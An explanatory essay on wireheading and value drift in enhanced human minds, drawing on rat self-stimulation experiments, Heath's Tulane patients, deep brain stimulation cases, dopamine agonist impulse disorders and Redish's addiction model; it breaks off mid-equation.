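# Value drift and wireheading in enhanced human minds

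## What enhancement, wireheading and value drift are

Human intelligence enhancement is any method that makes living people, or people yet to be born, markedly better at solving problems. Supporters hope it would speed up science and medicine. But the brain also produces a person's motives, so someone who only wanted to become cleverer might end up wanting different things. Writers worry mostly about two such outcomes. In wireheading, a person stimulates their own reward system directly and loses interest in whatever used to activate it. In value drift, a person's aims shift over time, perhaps a little with each enhancement, until the original aims are gone.

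A doctor who has watched patients die of Huntington's disease might raise her own intelligence to find a cure. In one version of this story, the enhancement works, but she spends her time on video games and gossip instead of research, and regrets it every evening. A shallow preference is what a person wants or chooses now, with present knowledge, mood and habits. A deep preference is what the same person would want after learning more and reflecting well. The doctor has a shallow preference for the games and a deep preference for finding the cure, a conflict that would be familiar to many unenhanced doctors.

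The doctor could instead be wireheaded. A surgeon fits her with electrodes that stimulate her reward circuits, and she stops going to work and feels no regret. Or she could undergo value drift without ever touching her reward circuits. She goes through ten upgrades in ten years, each of which leaves her quicker and caring slightly less about the people on the ward, and after the tenth she doesn't care whether they live. The disease goes uncured in every case. A friend could help the doctor who plays games just by reminding her of what she already wants, but a reminder wouldn't help the indifferent doctor.

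### How far enhancement has got

Nobody could make this doctor today. The route with the most customers is embryo selection, in which a company scores IVF embryos by their DNA and the parents choose which one to implant. In September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics announced a new intelligence score. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos, so choosing the best over an average one would gain about 7 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points, and many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle, as Exame noted in *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026). The American advertising industry's watchdog has told Nucleus to stop implying that it can pick out the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. ASRM (2025), the professional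 society of American fertility doctors, concluded that clinics should not yet offer this screening.

Gene editing would rewrite an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. It is still laboratory work. NPR reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that Origin Genomics, a New York company targeting inherited diseases, is testing its editing tools on cells from donated embryos, and that American law forbids making a baby this way. Selection and editing both affect who is born. The child has no earlier self who could have agreed to the change or whose values could have drifted, so the doctor's problems arise mainly with methods that act on a living mind.

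Drugs are the oldest of those methods and so far a weak one. The stimulants people take to study help them stay awake and attentive, but none turns an average problem-solver into an outstanding one.

Brain implants have made progress, all of it medical. In March 2026 China approved NEO, a coin-sized device with eight sensors that lets people with spinal cord injuries close a robotic glove by thought. Dhawan (2026), in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, describes it as the first invasive implant for movement that any country has cleared for routine use. Noland Arbaugh, the paralysed man whom Vance profiles in *The Merge*, has used an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink to move a computer cursor since 2024. Both devices restore an ability lost to injury, and they do so by reading signals from the brain, whereas an implant that changed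 a person's motives would have to send signals into it.

The most distant route is brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that an emulation must reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would still invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary left out. No method has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's whole brain. The startup Eon Systems has connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body and plans a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The neuroscientist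 Patrick Mineault says of such work that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signals take or how each neuron responds to current.

Any of these methods, taken far enough, might lead to a posthuman, which is a being descended from humans, by birth or by modification, with capacities far beyond any present human's. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) requires only one such capacity, which may be in health, thinking or emotional life. Someone who was still vigorous at 170 but no cleverer than before would qualify.

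### The reward signal and what a person values

A reward signal is the internal signal that a brain or learning system uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. Herd, Read and colleagues sketch how it works in mammals in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. When part of the brain registers that the animal has met a present need, such as food when it is hungry, the brain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger. This makes the animal more likely to repeat what it had just done the next time it is in a similar situation. Sights and ideas that reliably come before a reward gradually become rewarding too, which is how people come to work for money.

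Reward shapes what people want, but it is easily mistaken for the thing they want. When a doctor's experiment succeeds, she feels a surge of satisfaction that makes her more likely to run similar experiments, but she wants her patients to live. The reward signal is part of the mechanism that taught her to want this and keeps her working at it. In ordinary life, the signal and the thing she wants go together so closely that nobody needs to tell them apart.

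Wireheading means producing the reward signal directly, without the things in the world that normally cause it. Larry Niven coined the word in a 1969 science-fiction story, after experiments in which rats received electrical stimulation to the brain. Later writers extended it to any tampering with a reward system that defeats its original function. Once the doctor has her electrodes, the mechanism still strengthens whatever she did just before the signal arrived, which is now pressing a switch.

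Herd and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a person is offered implanted electrodes that bring constant ecstasy, making every moment seem profound and beautiful. The device switches itself off for long enough to let its owner eat and stay healthy, and it has none of the usual drawbacks of a drug. A mind that chooses whatever brings the largest total of future reward will accept the device, but one that judges the device by its effect on its present goals will refuse, because it can foresee that it would stop pursuing them.

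People seem to be a mixture of these two minds. Predicting what the world would look like after each choice, and then judging that world by one's present goals, takes a lot of mental effort. Herd and colleagues point to research suggesting that people do this for only some of their decisions and otherwise rely on a learned sense of what has been rewarding before. Even careful foresight may not save the doctor, because she has enjoyed new pleasures in the past and the idea of another already attracts her. That most people don't give up everything for euphoric drugs is weak reassurance. Herd and colleagues attribute this partly to the drugs being poor at sustaining the reward over the long run, and better technology could remove that limit.

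Not every intervention on mood is wireheading. A person's hedonic set-point is the level of mood they tend to return to after good or bad events. If the doctor raised hers but still felt worse when a patient died and better when one recovered, her reward signal would still respond to events in the world, from a higher baseline.

### Drift and ordinary learning

Value drift is a change over time in what a mind cares about for its own sake, when its earlier self did not intend the change. The phrase "for its own sake" excludes learning. If the doctor spends three years on a promising drug, sees it fail in a trial and moves to gene therapy, she has changed her method but not her goal.

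In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, the expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of P × U, where P is the probability of an outcome given the action and U is how much the agent likes that outcome. New facts change P but should leave U unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who hears that the shop has run out of orange juice has less reason to drive there, but likes orange juice as much as before.

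The same two writers then raise the obvious objection that human brains don't keep means and ends separate. A person who has driven to the same grocery store a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away. The drive began as a means and has become, in a small way, an end. Herd and colleagues describe the same process when they explain how money comes to attract people in its own right. By a strict reading of the definition, then, everyone's values drift all the time, including those of the doctor who has come to love the smell of her laboratory.

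This seems right, and it makes the distinction a matter of degree, but the distinction is still useful. We can ask how the doctor would react if her patients no longer needed her research. If a rival team cured Huntington's tomorrow, she would celebrate, perhaps a little ruefully, if she still wanted her patients well, but she would feel robbed if the research had become her goal. We can also ask whether correcting a factual mistake would reverse the change. She would have gone back to the drug if the drug trial had turned out to be faulty, but no correction of any fact would bring the indifferent doctor back to the ward.

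People can also be mistaken about what they value, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that decision theory can allow for this by treating a person as uncertain about their own U. Somebody who thought they loved orange juice, and then found that they hated most brands, has arguably learned something about themselves. The indifferent doctor might likewise claim that she never really cared about patients and that the upgrades let her see it. With enough ingenuity, one could redescribe any drift as a discovery, and nothing in the mathematics rules this out.

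Even the most favorable accounts of enhancement include doubtful changes of this kind. Bostrom imagines a person in the early stages of becoming posthuman who gives up four hours of television a day for playing the saxophone and writing a novel, and replaces weekends of talking about football with old friends with new friends and a campaign on behalf of political prisoners. Bostrom considers this a better life, and most readers will probably agree, though the old friends might not.

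### Four ways for goals to change

Herd and colleagues classify goal changes by what changes and by whether the agent intended the change. They wrote about artificial minds, but many of their examples come from people, and the scheme fits enhanced people well.

Motivation drift is an unplanned change in the motives themselves, as when somebody learns to like mushrooms. The doctor who comes to care less about her patients is another example. Representation drift leaves the motive in place but changes how the mind interprets the world, so the same motive leads to different acts. A person who decides that cows are really pets will start protecting cows, even though their feelings about pets haven't changed. A much cleverer doctor might come to define Huntington's by a protein in the blood, lower that protein, and consider a patient cured who still can't hold a cup, and she would sincerely say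 that she had never changed her mind about anything important.

The deliberate versions count as wireheading in this scheme. Motivation hacking is editing one's own motives or reward system so that satisfaction comes more easily, as with the electrodes. Representation hacking is arranging to perceive success where there is none, as the doctor would if she spent her days in a simulated clinic where every patient recovers. Herd and colleagues suggest that people show a mild taste for this when they play video games. They also count Buddhism as representation hacking because it teaches people to reinterpret what happens to them, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a new interpretation is a trick or an insight.

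The doctor's ten upgrades are hard to classify under this scheme. Each was a self-modification, a deliberate change that a mind makes to its own workings, including its motives. She chose all ten to improve her speed and memory, and her loss of sympathy was a side effect. Self-modification can therefore cause drift as well as be an alternative to it.

Herd and colleagues hypothesise that the process that makes human values drift also steadies them when beliefs collapse. Suppose a mind has one fixed goal, to make diamonds, which it understands as carbon atoms each joined to four others. When it learns about quarks and deeper physics, it may no longer be clear what counts as a diamond. Humans appear to avoid this problem because value spreads by association. This is how people come to value money and stamp collecting, but it also means that a Christian who helped the poor in order to obey God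 may lose the faith and go on helping, because helping has become rewarding in itself. For an enhanced mind, this is only partly comforting. The former believer's brain stayed the same while the beliefs changed, whereas an upgrade might alter the associations too.

### What the earlier self would have said

Some changes in ends look like progress. People have gone within one lifetime from indifference about slavery to opposing it, and few of them would want to go back. Reflective endorsement, approval of one's own desire or change after thinking it over, seems to separate such cases from decay. But the person who does the thinking afterwards already has the new values. The indifferent doctor may reflect at length and conclude that she is better off without a distraction, so her earlier self's verdict is more informative.

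That earlier self had a strong reason to say no. Agents tend to protect their present goals, because they would pursue those goals less well if their goals changed. This tendency is called goal preservation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a mind that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When the mind examines this desire, it keeps it, because the desire leads to the enormous cheesecakes it wants. By the same reasoning, the doctor who wanted to cure Huntington's would have refused her upgrade if she had known it would end her concern for patients. She accepted it because nobody had told her about that effect, or because each step was too small to seem worth refusing.

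Goal preservation protects whatever goals a mind has at the time. If someone offers to undo the damage, the doctor who wastes her afternoons on games will be grateful. The doctor with the electrodes will fight to keep them. The indifferent doctor will ask why she should want to care about patients again, which is a reasonable question given her current values.

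## Electrodes in the reward circuits of rats and people

No surgeon has reported implanting electrodes in a healthy person who wanted to be more intelligent and then tracking whether their goals changed. The nearest evidence comes from rats, which psychologists began to implant with electrodes in the early 1950s, and from a small number of people with epilepsy, chronic pain or mental illness. Experiments on rats can show how hard an animal will work for its own reward signal, while people can also describe what the stimulation feels like and whether they want it to stop.

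### Rats with a lever

The discovery began when James Olds, then at McGill University in Montreal, aimed an electrode at a part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep and hit a different nerve pathway. He gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode each time it walked into one corner of its box, and it kept coming back. By the second day he could lead it to any corner by shocking it after every step in the right direction. HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints his 1956 account, which includes a first test of whether the rat would choose stimulation over food. Olds kept the rat hungry for 24 hours, put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms, and stimulated it halfway along the right arm. It learned to run to that point and stopped there, never going on to the mash.

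In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 male rats and gave each rat a lever that sent current into its own brain. The effect depended on where the electrode lay, and SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the results by site. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a small region near the front of the brain, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the half-minute periods when the current was on and 6 to 21 per cent of those when it was off. A rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus rarely pressed, whether the current was on or off. Two rats with electrodes in a relay for hearing never pressed while the current was on, presumably because they disliked it.

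Olds (1958) mapped the effect more widely in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, rats worked for the current at 36 points and avoided it at 11. The rate of pressing ranged from about 200 an hour near the front of the brain to 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and sex. In part of the midbrain, it reached 7,000.

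Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus never seemed to get enough stimulation. One pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain were eventually satisfied. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

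Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the rats were seeking anything. An excited rat in a small box will press a large lever by accident, and perhaps each shock left an urge that the next one relieved. Olds addressed both doubts with a maze in which the current was the only reward. The rats' first run of the day, a full day after their last shock, fell from more than 100 seconds to 12 seconds by the fourth day. Excitement alone wouldn't have taught them the route, and an urge left by the last shock should have faded overnight.

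The current also seemed to work through ordinary appetites. At some sites hungry rats pressed faster than fed ones. At another, a castrated rat ignored even the strongest current Olds tried, until he injected it with testosterone. He concluded that the electrodes were exciting cells that food and sex normally excite, which would make the rats' behavior wireheading in the strict sense.

### Current or food

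Olds also measured how much pain the rats would endure to stimulate themselves. He placed an electrified grid between two levers, let a rat stimulate itself three times at one, and made it cross the grid for three more at the other. Well-fed rats crossing for stimulation endured far more painful foot shocks than rats crossing for food after a day without eating.

Olds's later essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes the most famous result. Rats had 45 minutes a day to press a lever for food, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When they could also press for brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating, and they would have starved if the experimenter hadn't stepped in.

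This is easy to overinterpret, because those rats had only one short session a day for everything and had to divide it between two levers. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave a single rat constant access to a working lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the test. To keep this up for so long, it must have eaten, drunk and slept during breaks from pressing.

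Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, point out that the self-starvation experiments used complicated schedules of food deprivation. Other scientists later got similar results with novel or stressful stimuli in place of the current. Furlanetti and colleagues ran current continuously for three to six weeks through the medial forebrain bundle of 12 rats. This tract carries dopamine fibres from the midbrain to the front of the brain and is a common site for self-stimulation experiments. With food always in the cage, the rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days, lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, and regained it while the current was still running. The current evidently doesn't abolish appetite, but these rats had no lever, and a rat that had to keep pressing one for the current might still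 skip meals.

The popular version of the story is exaggerated. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) write that the rats of 1954 pressed the lever until they died of exhaustion, unless the experimenters stopped them first. According to SimpleStudy, Olds and Milner tested each rat for about three hours a day over two to four days, then killed all 15 to see where the electrodes were.

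A teaching page from ENS Lyon, a French university, describes a rat with a septal electrode that is too busy pressing to eat. The septal area is a poor example, because septal rats were the ones that Olds saw slow down. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, compared septal and hypothalamic electrodes in food-deprived rats, and the hypothalamic rats were the ones that neglected their food.

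The rat experiments support the claim that, with an electrode at certain sites, an animal will work for current about as long as its body allows and will sometimes give up food it needs. They don't show that every rat with an electrode in its reward system will keep pressing the lever until it dies.

### Heath's patients in New Orleans

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, before Olds began his experiments on rats. Many of the patients had schizophrenia, and Heath hoped that electrically stimulating the septal area would restore their capacity for pleasure. He reported improvement in 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia. According to The New York Review of Books, the psychiatrists who heard these results objected that he had no adequate control group, and the psychologist Alan Baumeister later pointed out that two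 of the patients had died of brain abscesses after the operation.

Heath's 1963 report, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two patients who could stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. Its main finding is that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, so the rate alone does not show how much they enjoy it. One man, who had epilepsy, most often chose a button that stimulated part of his thalamus and made him irritable. He felt he was about to recall a memory and kept pressing in the hope of retrieving it. The other man, who had narcolepsy, used his button largely to keep himself awake.

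The best-known patient is a 24-year-old gay man known in the reports as B-19. In 1972 Heath and his colleague Charles Moan described their attempt to make him heterosexual. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) recounts that they stimulated the "pleasure sites" of his brain and had him watch pornography and spend time with a prostitute. When they let him stimulate himself, he did so as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. Moan and Heath wrote that he felt an almost overwhelming euphoria. They considered the treatment a success and reported that he later had an affair with a woman.

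One patient with no comparison can't establish that. B-19 had also received pornography, a willing partner and months of attention, and he knew very well what his doctors hoped to see. Any of these might have changed what he did, or what he told them, without changing whom he desired.

The ethical objections are more serious than the scientific ones. Heath was treating homosexuality, which is not an illness, although psychiatry at the time classed it as one. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that the profession's 1968 diagnostic manual listed it as a "sexual deviation". A troubled young man whose doctors regarded his desires as a disorder was badly placed to refuse, so any consent he gave is weak evidence that he wanted to change. According to proto.life, Heath also tested LSD and the drug bulbocapnine on African-American prisoners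 without their knowledge, allegedly for the CIA.

Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that professional and popular accounts praised Heath's work for almost twenty years, with rare exceptions, before sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. This matters for any future attempt to edit people's motives, because B-19 is the only patient here whose desires the doctors set out to change, and their goal reflected prejudices of their day that they showed little sign of noticing.

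Other early patients attracted less attention. Olds wrote in his essay that reports from people with electrodes were often confused but repeatedly positive, and that patients who stimulated themselves stayed happier and deteriorated less than patients on drugs. Some of those who stimulated themselves had cancer and had previously depended on morphine. Olds was not a neutral judge of brain stimulation, but he described people using a device for relief, and nothing in his account resembles the behavior of the rat that pressed for 26 hours.

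### The woman with a thalamic electrode

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest human case of compulsive self-stimulation. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the right side of a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensations from the body, to treat chronic pain that nothing else relieved. She could adjust the strength of the current with a dial.

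Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. She began running the device continuously at three quarters of its maximum, with short bursts at full power. These aroused her but never brought her to orgasm. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglected to wash and ignored her family. The finger that turned the dial developed a chronic ulcer. Full power gave her neurological symptoms, and she had several bouts of abnormally fast heartbeat, but she continued, and often tampered with the device to get more stimulation. In the last two years of the case history, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and a sense of being detached from herself, drank too much water, and did almost nothing.

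Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. It does show that such addiction can happen, but how often is unknown, because nobody knows how many people with similar electrodes noticed something pleasant and carried on with their lives. Published cases are few, though Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar report from 2005, about a man. The woman was also in severe pain before she first used the stimulator, and some of her self-stimulation may have been an attempt to escape it.

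She had agreed to an operation for pain and didn't expect the erotic effect, so she never considered beforehand the trade-off she ended up with. According to the case history, which Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length, she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. She had regrets, at least at times, which made her more like the doctor who plays video games than the imaginary doctor with electrodes. Because she still sometimes asked for help, her family could limit her use of the device on her behalf.

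### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

Surgeons now use deep brain stimulation routinely for Parkinson's disease and experimentally for some psychiatric illnesses. A battery under the collarbone sends pulses through a wire to electrodes in the brain. One target is the nucleus accumbens, a cluster of cells in the lower forebrain where many dopamine fibres end. Doctors stimulate it to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), depression or addiction, but the current can alter mood within seconds. *What's in a "Smile?"* (2004) describes an operation in which stimulating this region made a patient feel euphoric and smile on the side of the face opposite the electrode. Haq, Foote and colleagues reported that a young woman had a manic episode after they stimulated the area to treat her OCD.

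The most instructive case is a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety, whom the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described in 2012. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes the case in detail. The man's electrodes had eased his symptoms by the time he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety at each setting on a scale from 1 to 10.

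| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 | |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | |
| 4 volts | 10 | none | like being high on drugs |
| 5 volts | ecstatic | 7 | fantastic, but a bit too much |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both measures. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall with events. The man accepted this and left. He eventually stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

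Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors don't have to raise stimulation beyond a therapeutic setting because a patient asks, just as heart patients don't decide how their pacemakers are set. They saw nothing inherently wrong with using stimulation to raise a healthy person's mood, but objected that nobody had shown a benefit to weigh against the cost and surgical risk. Lone Frank, who wrote the *Nautilus* article, replies that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

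This man was not much like the rats. He found 5 volts too strong, and he was calm, at 3 volts, when he asked for a modest increase. His request may well have been a considered judgement about his own life. But a few minutes at 4 volts may also have given him a new standard for how good he ought to feel. His doctor could not have told from the request alone whether the current had produced his wish or revealed it.

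Specialists disagree about where such requests lead. The neurologist Helen Mayberg pioneered stimulation for depression at a different site, and she says it removes psychological pain without adding pleasure. One of her patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did. Mayberg predicts that people with electrodes in the reward system will demand "more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, told Frank that his patients had never become even mildly manic, and that too much current left them tingling as if they had drunk too much coffee.

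Electrical current near the nucleus accumbens also does not always make people chase rewards. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing* (Heldmann, Berding and colleagues, 2012), a 38-year-old man being treated for severe alcohol addiction made more careful choices in a gambling task with the stimulator on than with it off.

These calmer results are encouraging, but the German patient had to ask a doctor for more current, while the woman in the 1986 case could adjust it herself with a dial. If modern patients rarely stimulate themselves compulsively, that may be partly because they can't control the current themselves.

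### Wanting without liking

Olds and Milner's title claims only positive reinforcement, which means that the rats repeated whatever brought the current, but most people who hear about the rats assume that they were in ecstasy. The idea of pleasure spread with Olds's encouragement, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the two men with bringing pleasure into the brain.

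Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since the 1990s that this conflates liking with wanting. Liking is the pleasure of having something. Wanting, in their technical sense, is the pull that a reward, or anything associated with it, exerts on behaviour. It is more like a craving than a plan, and it can act on a person who sincerely believes the thing isn't worth having. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems. Dopamine drives wanting, while liking depends more on small patches of tissue that respond to the brain's own opioids. Berridge and Robinson also based a theory of addiction on this distinction.

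To test this, Berridge and Robinson needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on how hard an animal worked, so they used facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, and the rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. But when the researchers put sugar water directly into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did, so they still liked sugar even though they would no longer do anything to get it.

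Berridge also ran the opposite test with Elliot Valenstein, whose rat had pressed for 20 days. They stimulated the hypothalamus at sites where current makes a rat eat eagerly. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of distaste. In a more recent experiment, Berridge's laboratory stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever they touched a rod that gave them a painful shock. Some rats kept returning to it.

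Other laboratories have found animals that work hard for something they have no obvious reason to enjoy. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes experiments by Warren Roberts in which animals pressed rapidly for stimulation as long as they had to stay in the box, but escaped as soon as they found a way out. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports on mice that could press a lever to activate the cells that make them hungry. Mice that had learned to do this with food around kept pressing when there was none, but mice that had trained without food hardly pressed, so the stimulation was not rewarding in itself.

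A weakness of the argument is that it infers pleasure from licking. Rats can't report whether they enjoyed the sugar, and the licking reflex might persist without pleasure. The human reports help, though they are few and don't all agree. Heath's epileptic patient pressed for a sensation that irritated him. The woman with the thalamic electrode spent whole days pursuing an arousal that never resolved, and became anxious and inert. Both cases fit wanting without much liking. The German patient's rating of 10 out of 10 at 4 volts sounds like real pleasure. B-19's case is ambiguous. Moan and Heath wrote of euphoria, but Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach have noted that the reports never quote him exclaiming at how good it felt. Electrodes can probably produce liking, wanting or a mixture, depending on where the tip lies, and the rate of pressing doesn't distinguish them.

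This changes what the imaginary doctor should think about her electrodes. The device in Herd and colleagues' thought experiment brings constant ecstasy, and someone who cared only about their own happiness could reasonably accept it. A device that mainly produced wanting would offer such a person nothing. The doctor would press a switch all day, neglecting her patients and not even enjoying herself, and hardly anyone would agree to that in advance, whatever their values. But she might agree by mistake, because the first hour could well be pleasant, and because people who already had the device would press the switch so eagerly that they would seem to be enjoying it.

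More intelligence would not obviously have helped the woman in the 1986 case, because a craving like hers is not a belief that she could correct by thinking harder. She understood her situation well enough to ask her family for help, and the stimulator well enough to tamper with it. A more intelligent patient would presumably be better at both.

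## Drugs that change what people want

Drugs act on many of the circuits that Olds and Heath stimulated with electrodes, but they don't require surgery. Researchers can also study drugs in hundreds or thousands of people, whereas the evidence on electrodes comes mostly from single patients. Often the change in what patients wanted was a side effect of a drug they took for another reason.

### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

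Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, and patients become slow, stiff and shaky. Dopamine agonists make moving easier by activating the brain's dopamine receptors in place of the missing chemical. Some people who take them also begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, behaviours that doctors call impulse control disorders. The drugs act on the brain's reward circuits as well as its movement circuits. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease*, link the disorders to the drugs' action on the mesolimbic pathways, which carry dopamine to regions involved in reward.

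Daniel Weintraub of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues looked for four of these disorders in 3,090 patients, in a study that appeared in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they chose patients at random from those attending specialist clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed each one. A manufacturer supported the work. MDedge reported the rates when the team first presented them at a conference:

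| Current disorder | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

These figures cover a single point in time, and the risk over several years is much higher. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients who had had the disease for five years or less at the start. About 46 per cent developed an impulse control disorder within five years. These disorders were about four times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist as in those who never had, and higher doses and longer treatment both added to the risk. The study found no strong link with levodopa, the other main Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine.

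Estimates also depend on what researchers count. A European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found at least one such behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients, but it included hobbies pursued to excess and overuse of Parkinson's medication. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found impulse control disorders in 12.7 per cent of 613 patients and 1.6 per cent of 179 people without the disease.

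None of these researchers assigned the drugs at random, so the disease may cause the gambling, or doctors may give agonists to people who would have gambled anyway. The first explanation looks weak. In *Assessing impulse control behaviors in early Parkinson's disease*, Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2023) compared 401 patients who had not yet started treatment with 185 healthy people. By a broad definition, 20.7 per cent of the patients and 19.5 per cent of the healthy people showed some impulsive behaviour. The second explanation has more support, because the affected patients in the Spanish study more often had an impulsive personality or a history of such disorders from before the illness. For some people, then, the drugs may strengthen an existing inclination.

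It is much less clear how many patients notice the change. Weintraub's team found the disorders by asking patients, so at least some of them could describe what they were doing. But a patient may know that he spends his evenings at the casino without suspecting the tablets he takes for a stiff arm, and may think he has discovered a pastime late in life.

The desires usually fade when patients stop taking the drug. Corvol and colleagues report that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the agonist, and a review, *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, says that lowering the dose usually helps. The evidence on recovery is limited. In *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018) knew of only four earlier reports on how often patients recover. Still, recovery suggests that the patients'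 older aims had survived and that the drug had made something else more urgent. The imaginary doctor who no longer cares about her patients is worse off because she can't reverse the change by stopping a drug.

However, stopping the agonist also takes away its help with movement, so a patient who has developed a passion for gambling still has a good medical reason to keep taking the drug that causes it. Few people would have accepted the gambling in advance as part of the treatment. A patient who knows about the risk beforehand can ask a relative to watch their bank account and call the neurologist if there are signs of gambling. This is much harder to arrange once the patient wants to gamble.

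### A learning signal that expectation cannot cancel

Drugs of abuse change motives more reliably than Parkinson's medication does. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) proposed a mathematical model of how this might happen. The model builds on the finding that, in ordinary learning, dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a light or tone reliably predicts the reward, the burst follows the light or tone instead of the reward.

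Many neuroscientists interpret the burst as a prediction error, the difference between what an animal got and what it expected. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains this with a soda machine. If you pay for one can and get two, you will be keener to use the machine next time, and if you get nothing, you will be less keen. If you get what you paid for, you enjoy the drink but have nothing to learn.

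In the simplest version, an action has a learned value V, which starts at zero, and brings a reward R. The prediction error is δ = R − V. After each trial, V goes up by a fraction of that error, the learning rate, which we can set at 0.1. Suppose the reward is always 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so V becomes 0.1. On the second the error is only 0.9, so V becomes 0.19. It reaches 0.65 after 10 trials and 0.995 after 50, by which time the error has almost vanished and learning has all but stopped. (Redish's own equations also discount delayed rewards and count the value of whatever situation comes next.)

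Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not anything better than expected has happened. Redish represents this as an extra surge, D, and changes the rule for the error to

δ = the larger of (R − V + D) and D.

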